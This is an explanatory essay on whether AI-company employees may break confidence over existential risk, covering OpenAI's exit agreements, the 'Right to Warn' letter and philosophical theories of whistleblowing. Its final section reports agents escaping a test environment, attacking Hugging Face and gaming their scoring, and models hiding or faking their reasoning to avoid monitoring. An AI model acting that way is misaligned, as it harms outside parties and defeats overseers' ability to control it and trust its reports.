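# Who should judge whether an AI company's work is an existential risk: employee disclosure, its channels and its evaluators

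## What does an employee claim when they say their company's work is an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of what its future could have held. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm, such as thousands of deaths or billions in damage, that humanity would survive. Some current and former employees of frontier AI developers believe that their own work carries an existential risk. Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train the most capable general AI models. Much of what these employees know about the models is confidential. When one of them wants to disclose confidential information because of this belief, someone has to judge whether the belief is sound.

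Many people in the AI industry take the risk of extinction seriously. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including top executives of three leading AI companies. Fortune (2023) named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among them. An employee who warns of extinction may therefore be repeating a concern that their chief executive has publicly endorsed, and the two often disagree about something other than whether the risk exists.

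Disclosure means passing on non-public information about an employer's work so that someone will deal with a danger. An employee can disclose through an internal channel, such as a manager, a hotline or the board, or through an external one, such as a regulator, a legislator, the press or an outside evaluator (an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety claims). Whistleblowing is the more familiar word, but it presumes wrongdoing, typically a breach of law. For example, an accountant finds that the firm has booked sales that never took place. Documents show the breach, and the authority that enforces the rule can act on them without the accountant's opinion about the future.

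Warnings about AI often have no broken rule behind them. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose routine safety test reveals that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Is that illegal? A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, they write, but the answer is highly uncertain, and so, when they wrote, was the legal position of an employee who took the results in confidence to a government agency. California's whistleblower statute, which they considered the most important existing protection for people at these companies, covered only violations of law. (California has since enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI with whistleblower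 provisions of its own.)

Their hypothetical is an easy case in one respect, because the employee has a test result to show. Someone who fears extinction from a model two or three generations away has no such evidence. Proof that the fear was right would come too late to help. A mistaken fear would also be hard to disprove, because years may pass without a disaster and the employee can always say that the dangerous system has not arrived yet.

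### The exit agreements and the letter of June 2024

The public argument about who may warn of AI risks, and what they may disclose, grew out of a dispute over severance paperwork. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald, he had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program able to do anything a human can) in about 2050. By 2024 he saw a 50 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2027, and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo says that Altman claimed to agree but that not much changed. He resigned in April 2024.

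OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, found that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed broke it. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he valued his stake at roughly US$1.7 million and, in a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Others signed and kept quiet, and because they could not mention the agreement, outsiders did not know how many people it covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, by Adam Scholl and a co-author, puts the number of former employees under the restriction in the hundreds.

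Vox published its report on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Documents leaked to Vox a few days later suggested that he had known. According to Gizmodo, they appeared to show that he and other senior executives had signed papers that put departing employees' equity at stake. By 23 May the company was releasing a majority of its former staff from the non-disparagement clause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo kept his equity, and a spokesperson told CNBC, in a story that NBC Los Angeles carried, that OpenAI would also drop the clause from its standard exit papers.

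His refusal left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from disclosing what he had seen there.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, among them Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. According to Time, the other six stayed anonymous, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies, they wrote, have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with civil society,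 and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But they said that confidentiality agreements stopped those staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself, and that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because it focuses on illegal activity.

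*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes four requests of AI companies. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains what kind of information each request concerns and gives examples of how people could abuse that request or make it ineffective.

| Request to the companies | Information concerned, according to Saunders | One of his bad examples |
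|---|---|---|
| Make and enforce no agreement against risk-related criticism, and do not punish such criticism through vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions | OpenAI's threat to cancel the equity of leavers who would not sign |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise | Confidential information related to the concern | A phone line to a single board member, who can identify the caller and bury the complaint |
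| Support open criticism, in public too, so long as trade secrets stay protected | Confidential information other than trade secrets and intellectual property | A company that invites candid posts about its safety work and quietly reprimands the authors of negative ones |
| Do not retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern | An employee who ignores a working anonymous process and posts a rant containing intellectual property |

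In their request about going public, the signatories conceded that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Saunders illustrates failure with a company that allows itself 30 days to reply. The employee hears nothing, then talks to a reporter while keeping the confidential detail to a minimum. A missed deadline is easy to verify, but it is much harder to say whether a process has failed when the company replies on time and at length and the employee finds the reply unconvincing.

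OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied in general terms that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Google did not comment. In July, Anthropic faced questions about similar non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce those already signed, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

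### Three judgements in one warning

An employee who discloses confidential information because they believe their company's work is an existential risk has usually made three judgements. The first is a hazard claim, that the technology could cause a catastrophe. The second is a conduct claim, that the company did or failed to do something specific, such as skipping a test or misreporting a result. The third is that disclosure will make things better. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong.

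Kokotajlo's 70 per cent is a hazard claim. It also combines two risks, since "destroy or catastrophically harm" covers both extinction and disasters that humanity would survive. Assessing it requires evidence on how fast AI capabilities grow, whether methods for keeping systems under control will still work on much more capable ones, and how companies and governments would respond to early signs of trouble. That work needs machine learning researchers and forecasters, who disagree with one another. An employee may know what an unreleased model can do, which is very useful for forecasting, but cannot have observed systems that do not exist yet. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a sympathetic but impatient response to the letter, described such hypotheses as untestable for now and predicted that believers and sceptics would each find in the letter what they already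 thought.

Kokotajlo made a conduct claim when he told the New York Times about a test of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard it did so without the board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman disputed this when the report appeared. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. An investigator with access to the deployment logs and the board's minutes could settle which model Microsoft ran and who had approved it, without having to judge whether AI might cause human extinction.

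The exit agreements are an even clearer case, because the claim about conduct rested on a contract. A reporter obtained it, and the chief executive apologised within a day. The man behind that disclosure was also behind the 70 per cent estimate. He was right about the contract, which is some evidence that he is honest and willing to make sacrifices to speak out, but very little evidence about existential risk.

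Some people use evidence of misconduct to argue that a company's work is an existential risk. In August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo, in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, urged California's leaders to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and listed failings at OpenAI: the Indian deployment (which they now stated as fact), a major security breach, and the dismissal of a colleague, in part for raising security concerns. They conceded that none of this had caused catastrophic harm, and explained that truly dangerous systems did not exist yet. The inference is that a company careless with weak systems will be careless with strong ones. The worry is reasonable, and engineers in other industries treat near misses in much the same way. But only a reader who already accepts the hazard claim can conclude from these failings that OpenAI's conduct is an existential risk. The argument also leaves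 out an employee who has no misconduct to report but thinks the work would endanger humanity even if the company followed every procedure.

Confidentiality makes the imbalance worse. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee associated with the evaluation organisation METR, pointed out that a non-disclosure agreement already covers any criticism based on what someone observed inside a company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* quotes her, along with Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. Achiam saw the same arrangement as a good one, and said that staff had always been free to talk about doom in public, with the leaders' support, as long as they shared nothing confidential. By these accounts, employees may freely make the claim that outsiders cannot check, but must withhold the evidence that would support claims outsiders could check. Platformer gave a similar explanation for the thinness of the allegations in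 June 2024.

Whether disclosure would help is a further question, as the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, shows. He says he wrote a memo warning that the company protected its model weights (the learned numbers in a model) and algorithmic secrets too poorly against espionage, and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He says he received an official warning for doing so, and later learned, when OpenAI fired him, that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. The company's stated ground was a leak of information. If everything in the memo was correct, a board member who read it could order repairs, but if he had published it with the weak points described in detail, a foreign intelligence service could have used it too. To choose between those readers, an employee needs to know what each can do with the information and who else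 will see it, and expertise in machine learning offers little guidance on that.

Achiam's objection to the letter was mostly of this kind. He wrote that disclosing confidential information from a frontier developer "can be outright dangerous", and that the signatories wanted to let safety staff do it "based on their own judgement". He expected product teams to stop inviting such people to sensitive meetings, which would leave safety staff knowing less. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is a fair answer about objections raised inside a company, but it doesn't address the harder case of a colleague who might later take what she heard in the meeting to a newspaper. Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI's leadership, also thought the request about going public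 went too far as written. He would rather have companies adopt the other three requests and leave people to break confidence in an extreme case and accept the consequences.

### The possible judges

The employee is the default judge, because nobody else can consider the concern until the employee decides to raise it. The company has the records and most of the relevant experts, and it can fix a problem faster than anyone outside. But it could also lose money and reputation if its work is judged to be an existential risk, which is why Saunders wants someone without a conflict of interest to evaluate concerns.

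Outside experts could judge the claim independently if they had access to the evidence and kept trade secrets confidential. The state can compel a company to produce documents, and courts have long experience in establishing who did what. Courts have less experience with estimating a probability of extinction, and a judge in a retaliation case may only have to decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable, not whether it was true. The public would bear the harm and has the least information. Kokotajlo wanted a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" in charge, and there is a good argument for that, because how much risk of extinction to accept in return for the benefits of AI is not a technical question. But showing the public a confidential safety report would also reveal it to competitors and to anyone looking for a weakness.

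In Saunders's model company, an employee's anonymous concern goes simultaneously to every board member, to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technically trained official at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. It reaches a journalist only if these recipients fail to act.

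## When can the danger of the work justify breaking confidence?

An employee who joins a frontier developer promises to keep its secrets, and many philosophers who write about whistleblowing think that breaking such a promise needs a justification. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) gives two moral reasons against disclosure. The first is that it breaks a promise, which can leave the employee owing an apology or other amends even if breaking it was right. The second is that it is disloyal to colleagues, some of whom may lose their jobs over something they had no part in. Some philosophers reject the second reason. They hold that employees trade labour for money and owe the firm no loyalty beyond that (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Business Ethics*). Even on this view, employees have made a promise and must consider third parties whom the disclosure might hurt.

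How much justification an employee needs also depends on who receives the information. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes between reporting within the organisation, to a supervisory authority and to the public through the media, and says that going to the public raises the most ethical questions. Most of the theories in this section are about public disclosure.

Suppose an engineer who trains models at a frontier developer has come to think there is a one in ten chance that the company's later models will kill everyone. Internal documents helped persuade her, and she has access to them.

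### Preventing harm

The standard theory comes from the business ethicist Richard De George, who was thinking of engineers at large corporations who believe that a product is unsafe. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb. An employee may go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the employee has made the concern known to their superiors;
3. the immediate superiors gave no satisfaction, and the employee then exhausted the channels within the company, including the board of directors.

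De George thought that going public became a moral obligation only if two further conditions held:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the employee is right and the company's policy is wrong;
5. there is strong evidence that publication will in fact prevent the harm.

De George wrote of serious harm that a product *will* do. A car with a badly placed fuel tank will burn some of its drivers if enough people buy it, whereas the engineer estimates that her company's models will most likely kill nobody. It seems reasonable to extend the condition to grave risks, since a one in ten chance of killing everyone is hardly acceptable, even if everyone will probably survive. But if the condition covers risks, someone has to say how likely the harm must be and how the employee is supposed to know.

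De George's three conditions for permission to go public don't include documented evidence, which he requires only for a duty to do so. Novakovic's summary of his theory lists that evidence among the conditions for permission. The difference rarely matters for a faulty fuel tank, because the engineer who knows about the fault usually has the crash tests, but it matters a lot for extinction. De George's own wording allows an engineer with a sincere, well-argued fear and no documents to go to a newspaper once the board has turned her down, while Novakovic's does not. The stricter version seems better here, since colleagues and the public bear much of the harm if she is wrong.

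An employee may be able to document how little her company knows about whether its models are safe, even though she cannot document what a future model will do. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, his essay on the ethics behind his resignation from OpenAI, Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer for safety. Mathematical proof ranks highest, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. Extensive testing that tries and fails to bring out dangerous capabilities ranks somewhere in the middle. Lower down, a system has shown that it can be dangerous, and the developers have patched that behaviour without understanding it. Saunders calls this "unacceptably perilous" where the risks are catastrophic, because nobody knows how many similar problems remain. The lowest rank is "vibes", a general feeling among people who have used the system a little that it is probably fine.

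An impartial observer could read the company's records and work out which of these it was relying on, without an opinion about extinction. The observer would then accept a narrower claim than the engineer's, namely that the company has not shown its system to be safe. That claim may be enough to justify telling a regulator, and De George's test can be applied to it.

His demand for evidence of success is harder to meet. Several companies are building similar models, so even if her disclosure stopped her employer, the others could carry on. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives engineers a less demanding version of the list. The employee needs only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice, and she needs to use internal procedures only as far as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. The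 looser requirement on internal procedures would help an engineer who thinks a release is days away. The looser standard of evidence doesn't help much, because the most she can usually hope for is to make extinction a little less likely.

Taken literally, then, De George's theory could require an engineer to warn the public about a fuel tank but would almost never require her to warn them about extinction. This seems backwards. An obvious fix is to ask whether disclosure would *reduce the risk* of harm, but the theory would then need a threshold for how large the reduction must be, and with 8 billion lives at stake, any reduction can seem like enough.

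### Avoiding complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thought the standard theory was beyond repair. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, he wrote of "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule", which were of three kinds. First, the theory treats whistleblowing as a duty to help others at a tolerable sacrifice, but the sacrifice is often ruinous. Second, it requires a harm to prevent, but some admired whistleblowers spoke after the harm was done. An engineer who told investigators what had gone wrong before the Challenger space shuttle exploded could no longer save the crew. Third, it requires good prospects of success, which whistleblowers seldom have. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misunderstood the standard theory and misread its model cases, including Challenger.

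Davis's alternative is based on the employee's own part in the wrong. Under it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employee must blow the whistle when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. Davis's fuller statement adds that both beliefs must be justified and true, which is stricter than the law, where a reasonable belief is usually enough. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that the theory leaves out harm prevention because complicity is wrong in itself, whatever the wrongdoing leads to. An employee can therefore have a duty to speak even if she expects the company to ignore her.

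This removes the condition that the engineer found hardest to meet, and it fits how some people at AI companies describe their position. Saunders writes about a nightmare in which he is a physicist on the Manhattan Project who learns of Hiroshima and knows that he has "some small share of the responsibility".

Davis's theory does require a wrong, however, and even if the engineer is right that the models are dangerous, it doesn't follow that the company is wronging anyone by building them. She also needs a premise about when it is wrong to impose risk on others. Saunders offers one, that nobody should impose significant risks on other people without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. With that premise, the company may be doing wrong today even if extinction never comes, so the truth of her belief that it is doing wrong no longer depends on events decades away. Her employer would dispute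 the premise or say that it has the evidence.

How much an employee contributes to the work also matters. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, which is about public officials, argues that responsibility varies with a person's role and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to oppose unjust practices. By that standard, an engineer who designs training runs bears much more responsibility than someone who books the company's travel. A safety researcher's responsibility is harder to judge. Her work may make the models less dangerous, but it also contributes to the wrong if the company uses her tests to reassure the public about a model she thinks is unsafe.

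There are two reasons not to rely on complicity alone. First, Davis's theory implies that former employees cannot be whistleblowers, which many people find implausible, and which would exclude Kokotajlo and Saunders, who both spoke after resigning. More seriously, an employee who is thinking about her own complicity can forget about the people she wants to protect. If the engineer published the details of a dangerous capability, she would no longer be party to the company's secrecy, but she might also have made an attack easier, and the theory gives her no reason to check.

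### Accusing someone, and whose duty it is

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), Sissela Bok describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from inside their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. She finds three elements in whistleblowing, each with its own demands. It is dissent, so the employee should get the facts right and weigh the benefit to the public. It is a breach of loyalty, so the employee should try to raise the matter internally first if there is time. It is also an accusation against particular people, and the employee owes them fairness. Bok therefore wants the threat to be present or imminent, and concrete enough to assign responsibility for it, which distinguishes whistleblowing from dark predictions about the distant future.

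Hoke (2014), writing on the duties of civil engineers, quotes a similar standard from someone who could imagine an engineer breaching confidentiality over a danger "so serious, clear, and present" that ethics compelled it. The danger our engineer fears is as serious as any, but it isn't clear, because experts disagree about it, and much of it isn't present, because it would come from models that nobody has built.

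It is also hard to say whom she would be accusing. If her chief executive has signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, she can hardly expose him for running a company whose technology might cause it. She could, by contrast, accuse a named manager of hiding a test result. On Bok's account, then, voicing a fear of extinction is not by itself whistleblowing. This restricts her less than it may seem to, because she can usually explain her fear without breaking confidence. When she does want to use confidential facts, Bok's demand for something concrete and current is a good test of whether she needs to.

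More recent writers have asked whether whistleblowing is a duty at all. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) divide the field into theories that treat it as an extraordinary act of individual conscience and theories that treat it as an ordinary duty of an organisation's members. On the second view, members answer to one another, which allows the organisation to correct itself. In their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, they argue that individual dissent can deserve praise but isn't a duty. They think the duty belongs to the institution's practices of accountability.

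For some staff at an AI company this is plainly right. If someone tests models for dangerous capabilities and finds one, reporting it is an ordinary part of the job. But self-correction works when someone has departed from what the organisation is supposed to do. An engineer who trains a more capable model at a company founded to build AGI is doing exactly what her role requires. If that work is the danger, her colleagues have no breach of role to correct. Jing makes a related objection, that the theory suits organisations that are already transparent and where wrongdoing is a one-off event.

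Candice Delmas's theory suits the engineer better, although it concerns state secrets. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) calls the unauthorised disclosure of classified information "political vigilantism", but argues that it may be justified when it is suitably constrained and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. The engineer could meet this test without proving that extinction is coming. A company is not a government, but a decision that might end humanity is a public matter whoever makes it, and the company's own estimate of the risk would be highly relevant to public debate.

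It does call for constraint, which here probably means leaving out most of the detail. For example, the independent organisation that Saunders wants to receive employees' concerns could tell the public that it had received several and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue, without revealing what the concerns contained.

### Do the stakes settle it?

Someone impatient with these conditions might argue that extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people, and that a promise, a company's secrets and a career count for almost nothing next to that. An employee would then be justified in disclosing the work if there were any chance that it would cause extinction.

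The conclusion doesn't follow, because the case for disclosure depends on how much it would change the probability of extinction, not on the probability itself. The engineer's estimate of one in ten could be exactly right, and her disclosure could still have no effect on it. Suppose, for illustration, that her disclosure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability), it saves 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives, which would be a good reason to break almost any promise. But if it raises the chance by the same amount, 8,000 more people die in expectation, and she would have a good reason to keep quiet.

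So the case for disclosure depends on whether it would lower or raise the risk of extinction, and no one can measure that risk to within one part in a million. Her disclosure might lower the risk because a regulator delays a release, or because other companies look for the same fault in their own models. It might raise the risk because a less careful rival learns something useful from her documents, or because her company responds by shutting safety staff out of sensitive meetings, as Achiam feared. Counting the lives of future generations doesn't settle the question, since it multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor.

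A defender of the argument can say that the employee doesn't need to be certain whether disclosure raises or lowers the risk. If she thinks it 51 per cent likely that disclosure lowers the risk by one in a million and 49 per cent likely that it raises it by as much, the expected gain is 0.51 × 8,000 − 0.49 × 8,000 = 160 lives, which still outweighs her career. The arithmetic is correct, but if the true figures are 49 and 51, disclosure leads to an expected loss of 160 lives, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell the two cases apart by reflection. Large stakes magnify the effects of her errors as much as those of her insights, and the same is true for every employee who separately makes the same guess. Philosophers call the general pattern Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough stake lets a negligible probability dictate any choice.

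Employees can still sometimes judge the effect of a disclosure. As with Aschenbrenner's memo, much depends on who receives the information. It's hard to see how telling a board member about a skipped test would make extinction more likely, but if the engineer posts the model's most dangerous outputs on the internet, the harm is easy to picture and the benefit is vague. She can compare the two without putting a number on either. Because the stakes are so large, she also has reason to prefer steps that leave other options open. For example, she could go to a regulator before a newspaper, because she can't withdraw the information once it has been printed.

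The company can't appeal to this uncertainty only when it suits. Releasing a more capable model also changes the probability of extinction by an amount that nobody can measure. Executives may believe that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, but like the engineer, they are guessing whether a small effect is good or bad. Saunders describes a discussion at OpenAI about its safety framework, the policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a system in the "Critical" category, which covered dangers to humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release such systems unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. The chief executive remained the main judge of whether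 a system was safe enough and could overrule the internal advisory group.

Saunders would put the burden of proof on whoever imposes the risk. He wants a written case that treats costs and benefits with equal rigour, and independent parties to review it. The benefits should exceed the costs by a wide margin to allow for mistakes. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, though ten times might be. He thinks even a one in a thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first test of an atomic bomb. With today's population, that chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

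This is a strong reply to a company that dismisses its employee's fears as speculation while relying on speculation of its own. It supports telling someone who can demand to see the company's case. It doesn't show that every disclosure is justified. An employee who publishes dangerous information also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so Saunders's rule applies to her too. He recommends following rules because they limit the damage if the person following them turns out to be wrong, and an employee who is sure about extinction needs that protection as much as an executive who is sure about progress.

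### Refusing the work, or leaving

An employee who thinks the work is too dangerous can also stop doing it. According to *Employment—Recommending Termination of Employment*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association, found that a group of engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to help produce it for as long as they held that view. The board recognised that they would probably lose their jobs, and it did not require them to convince an impartial observer first. That seems right, because an engineer who refuses the work in error imposes much less risk on outsiders than one who publishes confidential information in error. In a later case, which concerned excessive costs and delays rather than danger, the board found that an engineer whose employer had rejected his reports had a right, but not a duty, to take them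 to the proper authority as a matter of personal conscience.

Refusing to do the work largely resolves Davis's worry about complicity, although a model the engineer has already trained will keep running without her. Refusal may also prevent harm if the company cannot easily replace the people who refuse, which is unlikely for a single engineer but possible for a whole team with rare skills.

Saunders thinks the safest default is for employees to resign when they can no longer uphold their own principles, for example when leaders withhold information from them or nobody corrects bad decisions. His model is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who resigned from the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Resigning breaks no confidence, but the objector can no longer argue from inside the company. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of the people who had argued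 against releasing Critical systems have since left OpenAI.

It also leaves the question of disclosure open, because former employees take what they know with them. Saunders had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid causing trouble for people who still thought it worth staying. He changed his mind when he saw the non-disparagement agreement, because he realised that if a dissenting member of the company's safety advisory group were dismissed, the same agreement could stop that person from telling the public or the government why.

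## Can an employee reasonably judge that the work poses an existential risk?

The engineer who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten can support her estimate partly with evidence that outsiders have never seen. She has used models that her company hasn't released, and she knows how they did on its safety tests. But her estimate also depends on what other companies and governments will do over the next decade or two, and her job tells her little about that. Others have more reason to trust her estimate if it rests mostly on what she has seen.

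### What employees can see

Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those they offered to the public. Outsiders saw some of this capability when an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Staff with access to such a model can find out what else it can do, and anyone who thinks that the danger grows with capability should want to know what they have found.

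Employees also learn about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and another outside organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test scored them and how to trick it. This incident had a victim outside the company, but when an agent misbehaves only on the company's own machines, the staff may be the only people who know.

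Employees can also compare what the company says with what it does. A published safety report mostly describes the model that customers will use. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they ran internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This would be hard for outsiders to check, but an employee who uses the internal model every day would probably notice.

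Employees know more than outsiders about how fast the models are improving, how often the models evade controls and what managers do about it. Outside forecasters have to guess at all of this from public material, much of which the companies write themselves. An employee who disagrees with outside forecasters may know more than they do.

### What employees say they believe

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews on frominside.ai with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google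 DeepMind, put it at about a half.

Other employees gave figures in public that month, many in response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, wrote that AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans", The Standard reported. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several more. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), thought the chance of extinction within the next decade was greater than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger gave a reason that a head of alignment should be in a position to know. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence",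 according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board and safety committee in September, also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

These statements don't tell us what a typical employee thinks. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) judged that most people at these companies were still optimistic about steering the technology without serious damage to society. AIWI has been recruiting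 staff at six frontier developers for an anonymous survey, which could show more accurately what employees think.

In November, Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Researchers have relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models altogether.

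All of these sources are anonymous. A reader can't tell how many are employees, how many saw the tests themselves, or whether most come from a few like-minded teams. Mills also gives no number for the "many" employees whose views the sources describe. An OpenAI spokesperson told her the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* pointed out that Axios included no response from executives to that allegation.

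It is also a different claim from Balesni's. A model might be too dangerous to release because criminals could use it to attack hospitals, even though such attacks would not end humanity. The claim is also easier to check, since an outside evaluator with access to the model could repeat the tests and see whether it hides its reasoning.

### Reasons to discount what they say

Frontier developers divide their work among many teams, so someone who prepares training data may know no more about the latest safety tests than a newspaper reader. They may also hear about an alarming result but not that a colleague found a bug in the test.

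Even an employee who saw every result would lack much of the knowledge needed for the forecast. In giving a figure of 70 per cent, Williams assumes that governments don't regulate and companies don't agree to slow down, which are political questions. Irving has said that companies overstate their coordination problem and that any of them could just stop. He may be right, but training models doesn't teach someone how executives respond to competition or how governments respond to a scare.

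People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Suppose that every member of a safety team puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent. If they all thought so before they were hired, their agreement is a result of recruitment and not evidence about the company's work. A survey at a public Harvard event on AI and existential risk gives some idea of how strong selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's average estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap to the self-selected audience, differences in wording and the two years between the surveys.

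For this reason, an employee's change of mind is more informative than a high estimate of the probability of extinction. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote in September that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. He gave no such estimate, but he doesn't seem to have had this worry when he joined the company, so something he saw or heard there may have caused it.

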